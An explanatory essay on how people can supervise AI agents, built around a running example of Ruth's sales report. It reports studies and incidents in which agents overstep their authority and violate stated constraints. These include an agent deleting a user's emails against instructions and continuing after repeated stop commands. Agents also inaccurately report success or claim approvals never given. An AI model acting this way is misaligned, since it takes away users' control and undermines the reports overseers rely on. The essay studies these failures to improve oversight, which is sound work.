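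First-person hedges did improve accuracy in a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. *I'm Not Sure, But* gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from an invented AI search engine. When the answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, because the hedges reduced overreliance. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* now recommends first-person hedges based on this study, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

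Both experiments used single questions and models that are now obsolete, so they don't show how well today's agents convey doubt. The readers' habits, such as trusting longer explanations, may have changed less. Neither experiment shows what happens when someone reads hedges from the same agent every day for a year.

### When hedging costs nothing

If Daniel says "I think" about everything, Ruth will start to wonder whether he knows his job. If he never hedges and is often wrong, she will stop trusting him. An agent faces neither consequence unless somebody creates one, and it could attach "please verify" to every number to protect itself from blame. Ruth would soon ignore the phrase, just as she would ignore an agent that always reports 70% confidence.

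For years, models mostly had the opposite fault, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which they hedged little and inconsistently. In one from 2023, their average stated confidence in their explanations was 94%, regardless of quality. In another, they were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when people most need to understand it.

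Making models hedge more would also make them hedge on many correct answers, because they aren't good enough at telling which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts this ability, called discrimination, at 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to get the error rate among the answers it still gives down to 5%.

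If the model hedged those answers instead, about 39 of every 100 answers would be unhedged, with 2 of them wrong, and about 61 would be hedged, with 23 of them wrong. The hedge would still be informative, because 38% of hedged answers would be wrong, compared with only 5% of unhedged ones. But about three in five hedged answers would be correct, and someone who checks every one and keeps finding nothing wrong may well stop checking.

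The objection is therefore strong against hedges that nobody scores or limits, and weaker otherwise. The Brier score penalizes needless doubt as well as false confidence, so developers can use it in training, as Hathidara did. Ruth can't retrain her agent, but she can limit its hedges by asking for the three figures most likely to be wrong. The agent then has to rank its doubts, and she gets a list short enough to check.

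### Words, percentages, assumptions and flags

An agent can report its doubt in several forms, and they suit different purposes.

| Form | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "The Leeds total is probably right." | Quick to read | "Probably" has no fixed meaning |
| Percentage | "I'm 85% sure of the Leeds total." | Ruth can compare it with past results | Looks more exact than it is |
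| List of assumptions | "I subtracted returns." | She can correct it at once | Omits assumptions the agent didn't notice |
| Flag on a step | "Two Leeds refunds have no matching sale." | Shows her where to look | Misses faults the agent didn't notice |

An agent's percentages become useful once there is a record of how often it was right. If totals that the agent called 90% certain have been right 60% of the time over many reports, Ruth can read its next "90%" as 60%. This correction fixes calibration but not discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error from 42 points to 1 by adjusting its forecasts afterwards, but the adjusted forecasts were no better at picking out the failures. Percentages are also most useful to software, which can stop a payment when the agent's confidence is below a set threshold.

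For a report that Ruth will read herself, assumptions and flags are probably better. An assumption deals with doubt about what she wants, and a flag deals with doubt about the work. She can respond to either without deciding what "85%" means. The experiments above tested words and percentages, so this preference rests on the reasoning about the two kinds of doubt. With her quarterly report, the agent might write:

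> I subtracted returns, as in last quarter's report. I can change this if the board should see sales before returns instead. Two Leeds refunds, totalling £6,200, have no matching sale. I left them in, so the Leeds total may be too low. I compared the other regions with the ledger, and they agree.

Ruth can settle the point about returns with a one-word answer. She can send the two refunds to Priya, who may recognise them. The last sentence is useful only if the agent actually compared the other regions with the ledger.

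## Keeping shared context over a long task

Ruth's agent had just opened last quarter's report, so it could say that it had subtracted returns "as in last quarter's report." If she had settled the point with Daniel on Monday, he would still remember on Thursday what she decided and whose idea it was. A language model keeps no memory of its own between replies. For each reply, the harness has to send it all the text it should take into account, and the model has no access to anything the harness leaves out.

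### How an agent carries a conversation forward

The *context window* is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. At first everything fits, including the brief, Ruth's messages, the agent's replies and every file it has opened. Files take up far more room than conversation. Ruth's instructions might come to fifty words, but if the agent has to read 3,000 emails of 200 words each, the emails alone would fill a 150,000-word window four times over.

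When the window is nearly full, many harnesses use *compaction*: a model summarises the work so far, and the summary replaces the full record. Suppose the record includes these exchanges:

- Ruth tells the agent to subtract returns.
- The agent suggests counting Wales as part of the West region. Ruth answers a different question and never comes back to it.
- The agent suggests estimating some missing Leeds refunds. Ruth says no.

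The summary might read: "Subtract returns. Wales counted with West. Some Leeds refunds missing." This records the suggestion about Wales as a decision and omits Ruth's refusal, so the agent may estimate the refunds. On a long task, each compaction summarises the previous summary, and an instruction with a 95% chance of surviving each compaction has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

An agent can carry information into later sessions by saving *memories*, which are short notes in a file or database. A model usually decides what to note, and most memory systems store facts, preferences and events without recording who proposed something or whether the other side accepted it. A standing instruction file also carries over. Compaction can't damage the file itself, but the file can go out of date, and it contains only the decisions that someone added.

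In a later session, the harness often searches the saved notes and gives the model only the few that look most relevant. If Ruth asks for "the same treatment as the office we nearly closed", the search may miss the note about Leeds.

In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested models on references like this with 400 questions about recorded conversations, such as what colour the sofa was in the room with the television. In one set of conversations, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of the questions about location correctly when it had the whole conversation, 34% when it had a summary, and 8% or 20% when it had retrieved excerpts, depending on the search method. Summaries and excerpts often mention the sofa and the television but not that they are in the same room. Current models would probably score higher on all of these tests, but they can't recover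 a connection that the summary omits.

### Instructions that arrive over several messages

Models can also lose track when the whole conversation is still in the context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction asked how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asked only how long until Jay was ready for the snowball fight. A simulated user then supplied the other facts, at most one per message. As a check, the models also received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

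The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the pieces arrived separately. With the list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. These are the scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the experiment:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97 | 96 | 68 |
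| Database queries | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Calling software tools | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| Maths problems | 90 | 89 | 64 |

The models could answer after every message on these tasks, and a right answer at any point counted as success. They often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their wrong answers. Their best runs were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller follow-up with two models, splitting an instruction over just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

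Repeating the instructions helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 93 with the original instruction and 59 when it was split across messages. It scored 65 when every message repeated all the earlier pieces, and 77 when the user restated everything once at the end. The same pieces in a new conversation scored 91. Both of the last two cases included a full restatement, so the 14-point difference probably comes from the earlier conversation still in the context window. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. Removing a model's earlier replies recovered some of the lost performance, and in some failures a detail the model had invented early on misled its later replies.

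Newer models still have the problem, though estimates of its size vary. The Decoder reports in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the model that graded the answers had no access to the evidence the agent had gathered for earlier requests.

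Developers can reduce the drop through training. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a split instruction as they would to a complete one, which restored the models to 92–100% of their single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead used a second component to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which also helped considerably without retraining the model.

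These results seem to conflict with *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, where agents did better when requirements arrived in stages. One possible reason is that a coding agent can reopen its files and run the program after each change. Another is that a software requirement often makes sense by itself, while the question about Jay can't be answered without the later facts. Laban and colleagues argue that tests made up of self-contained steps overestimate how well models handle conversation. If this is right, Ruth can safely add a new section to a report halfway through, but she shouldn't explain the report's purpose a piece at a time.

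### What was agreed and what was only suggested

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal agents remember which arrangements their users have accepted. They created histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. In one history, the agent offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version and moves on without responding in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It gets credit only if it acts correctly in both versions.

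Four fairly small or inexpensive models, each tested with four memory systems, got between 0% and 23% of these pairs right. An agent that ignored the user's reply and tossed a coin each time would average 25%. The same memory systems can do well on ordinary memory tests. MemOS with the Qwen model, for example, scored 75% on a test of updated facts but 11% on this one.

The agents also did badly when they could see the whole history, scoring 3–14%. The table shows where the errors arose.

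| Memory | Lost when writing the note | Lost in retrieval | Available but not followed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

Remembering more can make this worse. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen with Mem0 the text of the assistant's proposals, but not the user's responses, it carried out 53% of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26%. They also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals these agents kept in memory, they recorded 86–100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user. An agent reading these notes in a later session cannot tell from them that the user never agreed.

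Stating explicitly whether the user had accepted each proposal helped the DeepSeek model more than extra reasoning did. Given only the proposals, the model scored 4% without reasoning and 7% with it. When it was also given the status of each proposal, it scored 43% without reasoning and 73% with it.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, and when it applies. Fixed rules check the ledger before any action with serious consequences. With LangMem, the ledger and rules reduced unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. The two models still got only 36% and 51% of the pairs right, so the ledger mainly made them safer. They probably still asked about some arrangements the user had already accepted.

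The histories in this experiment are artificial, and acceptance is often less clear in real chats. In one collection, users gave no response to 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly. Clark and Brennan count a relevant next turn as evidence that the listener has understood, but a listener can understand a proposal without agreeing to it. If Ruth goes straight on to the charts after the suggestion about Wales, she has probably read it, but she may have thought it was a good idea or meant to come back to it.

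### Shared shorthand

The names two people settle on are also part of their shared context. In the basket experiment by Zeng and colleagues, one human pair was calling a basket "scary rodent" by the third round. Someone in another pair could just say "the one we worked hard on last time".

GPT-5.2 received the full conversation history, including all the earlier names, but it didn't use those names as people do. When two copies of the model worked together, they used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round, and their word count had not fallen by the last. When a person would have typed "got it", the model often repeated the whole description. People who worked from its descriptions rated it 2.12 out of 5 on whether the collaboration had improved.

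Telling the model to be brief may not fix this. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which person-model pairs did poorly even when the model was told to give short, humanlike descriptions. In another study they cite, training models to develop shared names shortened their messages by up to 26%. Until agents develop shared names reliably, Ruth should write down what her shorthand means. If "the Leeds problem" refers to refunds with no matching sale, a one-line definition will help more than repeating the phrase.

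### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on a computer in her home, and she controlled it from her phone. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune on 23 February, reported the incident based on Yue's posts. The same process had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces a description of Yue's screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asks what the agent is doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she tells it to stop, but it keeps running commands. She had to run to the computer to shut the agent down.

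Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshots targeted everything older than 15 February except the messages on a "keep list", which fits Windows Central's account better.

Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, since she had given the instruction in the chat and the test inbox was much smaller. But it is her inference, and none of these accounts includes a log of what the summary contained. Another user suggested that OpenClaw's standing files might have contained an instruction to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't worked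 that part out.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Those messages came after the summary, so it can't have removed them. The harness may have held them back until the model finished what it was doing, but the accounts don't establish this.

Afterwards, the agent agreed that it had violated her instruction, apologised, and reported that it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. The apology is little evidence of the cause, because a model can write one based on the complaint alone. The new rule is more useful because a later session can load it, but it works only if the model reads and follows it. Restricting the agent to reading and labelling emails, without permission to delete them, would have protected the inbox whatever the summary left out.

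### Handovers between hospital shifts

Doctors face a similar problem at the end of every shift, when they hand their patients over to a colleague who wasn't there. I-PASS, named after its five parts, is a standard way of doing this. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is (illness severity), summarizes the case (patient summary), lists what remains to be done (action list), and explains what might go wrong and how to respond (situation awareness and contingency planning). The incoming doctor then restates the main points aloud and asks questions (synthesis by the receiver).

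Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They compared admissions before and after it was introduced, 10,740 in total, and published the results in 2014 as *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
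| Harm that staff could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Non-preventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the wards had healthier patients in the second period. But the trial had no control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so the figures don't show how much the spoken summary contributed.

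Compaction resembles a hospital handover that includes only the patient summary. It may leave out what to do if something goes wrong, and nobody checks what the receiver has understood. The agent can fill part of that gap by restating what it has understood, but only if someone who remembers the original conversation reads the restatement. In a hospital, the outgoing doctor is still there to do this. The agent can compare its restatement only with the summary, so Ruth has to check it.

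### Whether instruction files help

Software developers often keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project to tell coding agents how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results with and without such files. Files written by a language model slightly reduced the share of tasks the agents solved. Files written by the project's developers helped slightly at best, and both kinds raised the cost of a task by more than 20% on average.

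The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, which led them to run more tests and read more of the project than the task needed. The files written by a model also mostly repeated what the agents could find elsewhere, and they became useful when the researchers removed the project's other documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only the minimum requirements.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (2026) is more favourable. Across 124 code changes in ten projects, agents with a file took about 29% less time and wrote about 17% less text, and they completed tasks at similar rates. The two studies used different projects and measured resource use differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both gave agents separate programming tasks, so neither tested whether a file preserves a decision from one week to the next,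 which is the main reason Ruth would want one.

### What to write down, repeat and have the agent restate

Ruth's file should hold what the agent can't find elsewhere and what would do damage if it disappeared. That includes her definition of an active customer and the rule against sending reports to anyone else. It shouldn't include general advice to be careful, or a description of folders the agent can list for itself. Decisions made along the way can go in a short ledger:

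| Arrangement | Proposed by | Status | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract returns | Ruth | Agreed | All sales reports |
| Count Wales with West | Agent | No answer yet | Nothing until Ruth decides |
| Estimate missing refunds | Agent | Rejected | All sales reports |
| Send reports only to Ruth | Ruth | Agreed | Everything, until she changes it |

The agent can keep this record up to date, but Ruth should check the status column occasionally, since agents tend to record their own suggestions as her wishes. The record should also include rejected ideas, because an agent that no longer has access to the refusal may well suggest the same idea again.

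Ruth doesn't need to repeat everything, but limits are worth repeating just before an irreversible step and when a job moves from a small trial to the real data. Yue's instruction had worked for weeks, but only in an inbox that may never have filled the context window. If the requirements have built up over many messages and the work has started to go wrong, Ruth would do better to ask for a list of everything she has requested, correct it, and start a new conversation with the corrected list. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, starting fresh this way recovered almost all of the lost performance, while restating everything in the old conversation recovered about half.

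The best times for the agent to restate its understanding are at the start of a new session, after compaction, and before an irreversible step. "Do you remember the rules?" invites a yes. Ruth could instead ask what they have agreed, what is still undecided, and what the agent must not do without her. The agent might reply:

> We agreed to subtract returns and to count Wales with West. You rejected estimating the missing refunds. I won't send the report to anyone but you.

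Ruth can now see that Wales is wrong and correct it before the agent calculates the totals. A correct restatement would show only that the information is in the context window at that moment. The next compaction could still remove it, and the agents with the full history often failed to act on the information in it. For anything as serious as deleting an inbox, Ruth should also withhold the permission the agent would need to do it.

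## Correcting the agent and checking its report

Ruth can prevent the mistakes she foresees by withholding a permission. Other mistakes appear while the agent is working or after it says it has finished. She has to notice them and tell the agent what is wrong.

### Ways to steer the work

Ruth can approve each step before the agent takes it, watch the work and interrupt if needed, or wait for the result and ask for changes. Suppose the agent is about to save the new report over last quarter's. An approval prompt lets her refuse. If she is watching, she may interrupt in time. If she waits for the result, she may discover the loss only when somebody needs the old file.

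People do some of their steering before the agent starts work. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits on their agents in advance, planned tasks with them, monitored the work and reviewed it afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before any consequential step and asking for confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

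By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This is less safe than it sounds, because it leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user with a reliable agent would also approve most steps.

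Suppose Ruth's agent asks for 60 approvals while it writes a report, and one of the requests is to overwrite an old file. At ten seconds each, reading them all takes ten minutes, and 59 of them need no correction. If she reads the first 20 and approves the rest unread, she has a one-in-three chance of reading the request to overwrite the file.

Anthropic's auto mode lets software decide which actions can go ahead. Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have let the action through in 11% of cases.

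### More freedom and more interruptions

People supervise Claude Code differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They broke in on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that begins when the agent starts and ends when it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

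The two trends are compatible because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it. Anthropic therefore sees a shift from approving steps to monitoring the agent. It also mentions other possible causes, including that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and that new users start with approvals switched on. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

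Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

Most turns are too short for much supervision. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

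Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If Ruth's work had the same proportion of them and her agent asked for approval only before irreversible ones, she would see about one prompt for every 125 actions, few enough that she might well read each one.

Anthropic warns that these habits may not spread quickly beyond programming. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal or financial document may take as much expertise as writing it.

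### Two records of the same product

Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that the gap widened on harder tasks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of session logs shared by consenting developers, suggests the opposite. It also counts *pushback*, where a user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. The comparison below uses the September 2026 version, and its percentages cover only Claude Code sessions.

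| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Claude Code users in general | 589 open-source developers (all agents) |
| Sessions | 500,000 | Almost 18,000, about 69% with Claude Code |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Agent stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | 3.0–3.2% of turns |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5–5.2% of turns |
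| User pushes back afterwards | Not reported | About 46% of turns |

Users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of turns in SWE-chat. The interruption rates in the two records are similar, and SWE-chat's is if anything lower. The records therefore differ mainly in how often the agent asks questions. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising but don't explain it.

Part of the answer may be that each side counted different things. Anthropic had a model sort the reasons why Claude stopped. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in only 13%. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a question with Claude Code's built-in tool for asking the user, which presents a set of options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed every question that the agent typed as ordinary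 text. The whole collection contains 8,601 uses of the tool and about 229,000 user messages, or just under 4 uses per 100 messages. That is close to the reported 3%, but it doesn't prove that they counted only those uses.

The two studies also cover different people. SWE-chat covers early users of a new logging tool, and about 16% of its sessions come from the project that makes the tool. For comparison, another Anthropic study, on expertise, drew on about 235,000 people. Developers who publish their logs may write fuller instructions, leaving the agent with less to ask about, though neither of the two studies tested this.

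Task difficulty could also matter. Anthropic's agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues didn't sort tasks by complexity, but agents in their data asked questions on 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and on 2.7% when the user wanted it explained or tested. A collection with more requests to explain code would show fewer questions. All three explanations are conjectures, and more than one could be true. Change over time seems less likely to explain the gap, because the SWE-chat rates stayed fairly steady from January to September.

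The 46% pushback rate counts changes of direction, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as corrections, so it doesn't mean that nearly half the agent's work was bad. The model that labelled the messages agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether something was pushback. Another model rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, although the collection leaves out sessions whose work the developer abandoned entirely. Developers kept about 59% of the code that agents wrote. Correcting a first attempt seems to be a normal part of the job for many developers.

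Some corrections come just after the agent has made a plan, when there is no work to undo. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions overall. Ruth can create the same opportunity by asking for a five-line plan before the agent writes the report.

### What people complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what provokes developers to push back, which a count of pushback doesn't show. The study covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. A language model searched them for *breakdowns*, cases where a developer's correction or complaint showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these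 and accepted 93%.

Some breakdowns belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All | In a code editor | On the command line | Share over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a stated constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% | Rose |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27% | 28% | 24% | No clear trend |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% | 20% | 27% | Rose |
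| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% | Fell |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% | Fell |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% | Fell |
| Got a command wrong | 3% | 2% | 4% | No clear trend |

In one case of misread intent, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. In a case of overreach, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides, but the developer had wanted landscape throughout.

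Clearer briefs would have prevented only some of these breakdowns. Tang and colleagues attribute 15% to an underspecified instruction and 36% to the agent failing to follow a clear one. They couldn't determine the cause of another 27%. They attribute just 4% to lost context, but a chat log rarely shows what was still in the context window, so some rules that the agent seemed to ignore may have been lost during compaction.

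About 90% of the breakdowns took up the developer's time or damaged trust without harming the project. In 8%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 cases the damage was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. These cases are the strongest argument for an approval prompt before steps that are hard to reverse.

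Only 1,504 cases, or 9%, had a resolution visible in the log. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. In 6% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers' supervision. That may be right, but the 91% is largely a result of how they chose the cases, because the data exclude mistakes the agent spotted before anybody complained.

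From February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns fell by roughly 0.8 per hundred user messages each month, while violated constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. A growing share can still mean fewer cases. For example, if breakdowns fall from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while inaccurate reports rise from 20% to 30% of them, inaccurate reports fall from 2 to 1.8 per hundred messages.

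The rise in violated constraints is better supported than the rise in inaccurate reports, because it appears both in code editors and on the command line. The increase in inaccurate reports is too small within either group to rule out chance. Part of the overall increase may come from the growing use of command-line agents, which had more inaccurate reports throughout.

Breakdowns also tended to recur. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% after a session without any. This may be because some projects are harder, but a correction made in conversation can also fail to carry over to the next session. If Ruth has to make the same correction twice, she should add it to her standing instructions.

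### What the logs leave out

The table counts only complaints, so it misses mistakes when the developer fixes the line, closes the window or never notices the error. Small coding errors are therefore probably more common than the table shows, while the count of broken rules is closer to complete because people tend to protest about them. The logs also come only from people who publish them. More than a quarter of the sessions are from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent.

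In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a model to look for misbehaviour in about 43,000 sessions with the company's internal coding agent, whether or not anyone had complained. They found it in 29% of sessions. In 16% of sessions the agent hadn't followed instructions, and in 7% it had made changes nobody requested. The rest of the problems were loops and failed tool calls.

Their system, Wink, also does some of the monitoring. A second model reads the record at regular intervals and, if it detects a problem, adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's context. When Wink stopped after one correction, another model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of cases. Recovery means that the agent stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, so the task could still have failed. Better evidence comes from a 15-day trial with Wink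 switched on for half of the traffic. Engineers in that half intervened significantly less per session.

### When the agent exceeds its authority

An agent can finish a task and still do something it had no right to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It returns a good list, but has already deleted a few promotions. She has lost nothing important, yet the decision was hers. (The inbox incident described earlier began with much the same request.)

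Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a test of whether the agent completed it, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. The software didn't block those actions, but the agent could always finish without them. A simulated user answered questions and refused permission for anything on the list, but didn't volunteer where the limits were. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

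The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, harness and reasoning level to 26.6% for the worst. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action, so completion did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning made almost no difference to the rate (19.1% against 19.3%).

In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped at a rate of 17.9% when doing so could cause direct harm and 20.8% when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more violations than malicious instructions planted in it, at 23.5% against 17.6%. This may be partly because developers have put a lot of effort into making agents resist planted instructions.

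Zhang and colleagues say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. The study doesn't support that as an everyday rate, because every task was based on a case in which an agent had already gone wrong. Many harnesses would also block some of the actions. The everyday rate could still be higher, though, because the study used short tasks and counted only the actions on each task's list.

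Agents that consulted the user before finishing still exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning level and type of task. Consulting may have prevented violations, or agents may have consulted more often in runs where they were already more careful.

The order in which an agent does things also seems to matter. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on company tasks with access rules, agents looked something up before acting in over 99% of runs, but they often acted before checking whether they were allowed to. When the action was forbidden, they did harm before they had enough evidence in 33% of runs. Two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol, nearly always read the policy first, and they did harm this way in only 7% and 10% of those runs. Once the strongest agents had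 the evidence, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Ruth could therefore tell her agent to read the access rules for a folder before opening any file in it.

### When the agent says it has finished

Inaccurate reports cause particular trouble because they discourage checking. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a piece of work was complete. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a required database column was missing.

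Estimates of how often agents' reports are inaccurate depend on what counts as inaccurate. Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions, though some sessions had several. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions and finds severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. One agent claimed approval that a reviewer hadn't given. Tang and colleagues' count includes agents that tested too little and announced success too soon, which they could have done without misrepresenting what they knew. An honest mistake in the Leeds total would harm Ruth as much as a misrepresentation.

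Agents may make more of these claims about work that is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes agents overselling their work, and acknowledges that difficult tasks and long unsupervised runs probably make the problem more common and more visible. An agent can also honestly misjudge how likely it is to have succeeded, as the calibration results showed.

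Even when an agent truthfully reports that its work passed the tests, the work may not be usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave software tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now well out of date. It passed the project's own tests 38% of the time, but when the researchers reviewed a subset of its changes, none was ready to merge as it stood. Newer models do far better work, but the limits of tests described earlier still apply.

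### Checking a finished task against the brief

Suppose the agent sends Ruth the quarterly report with the note from earlier: the agent subtracted returns, two Leeds refunds have no matching sale, and the other regions agree with the ledger. She can check the work in this order.

1. **Reread the brief before the agent's note.** The note describes what the agent did, so it won't draw her attention to something the agent forgot.
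2. **Open the report and compare it with each requirement.** For example, it should leave out the forecast.
3. **Trace the most important figure back to its source.** The board is deciding about Leeds, so she opens "Q3-final" and works out that total herself. If the report shows the total before returns, the agent didn't subtract them, whatever the note says.
4. **Check some other records at random.** If a tenth of the records behind the report are wrong, ten random ones have a 65% chance of including at least one error, and twenty have an 88% chance. If only one in a hundred is wrong, twenty records reveal it just 18% of the time. Sampling is good at finding widespread faults and poor at finding rare ones.
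5. **Look at what the agent did along the way.** The harness's record of actions usually shows whether it opened payroll, changed a file or emailed somebody. The folder's history and her sent mail can help too.
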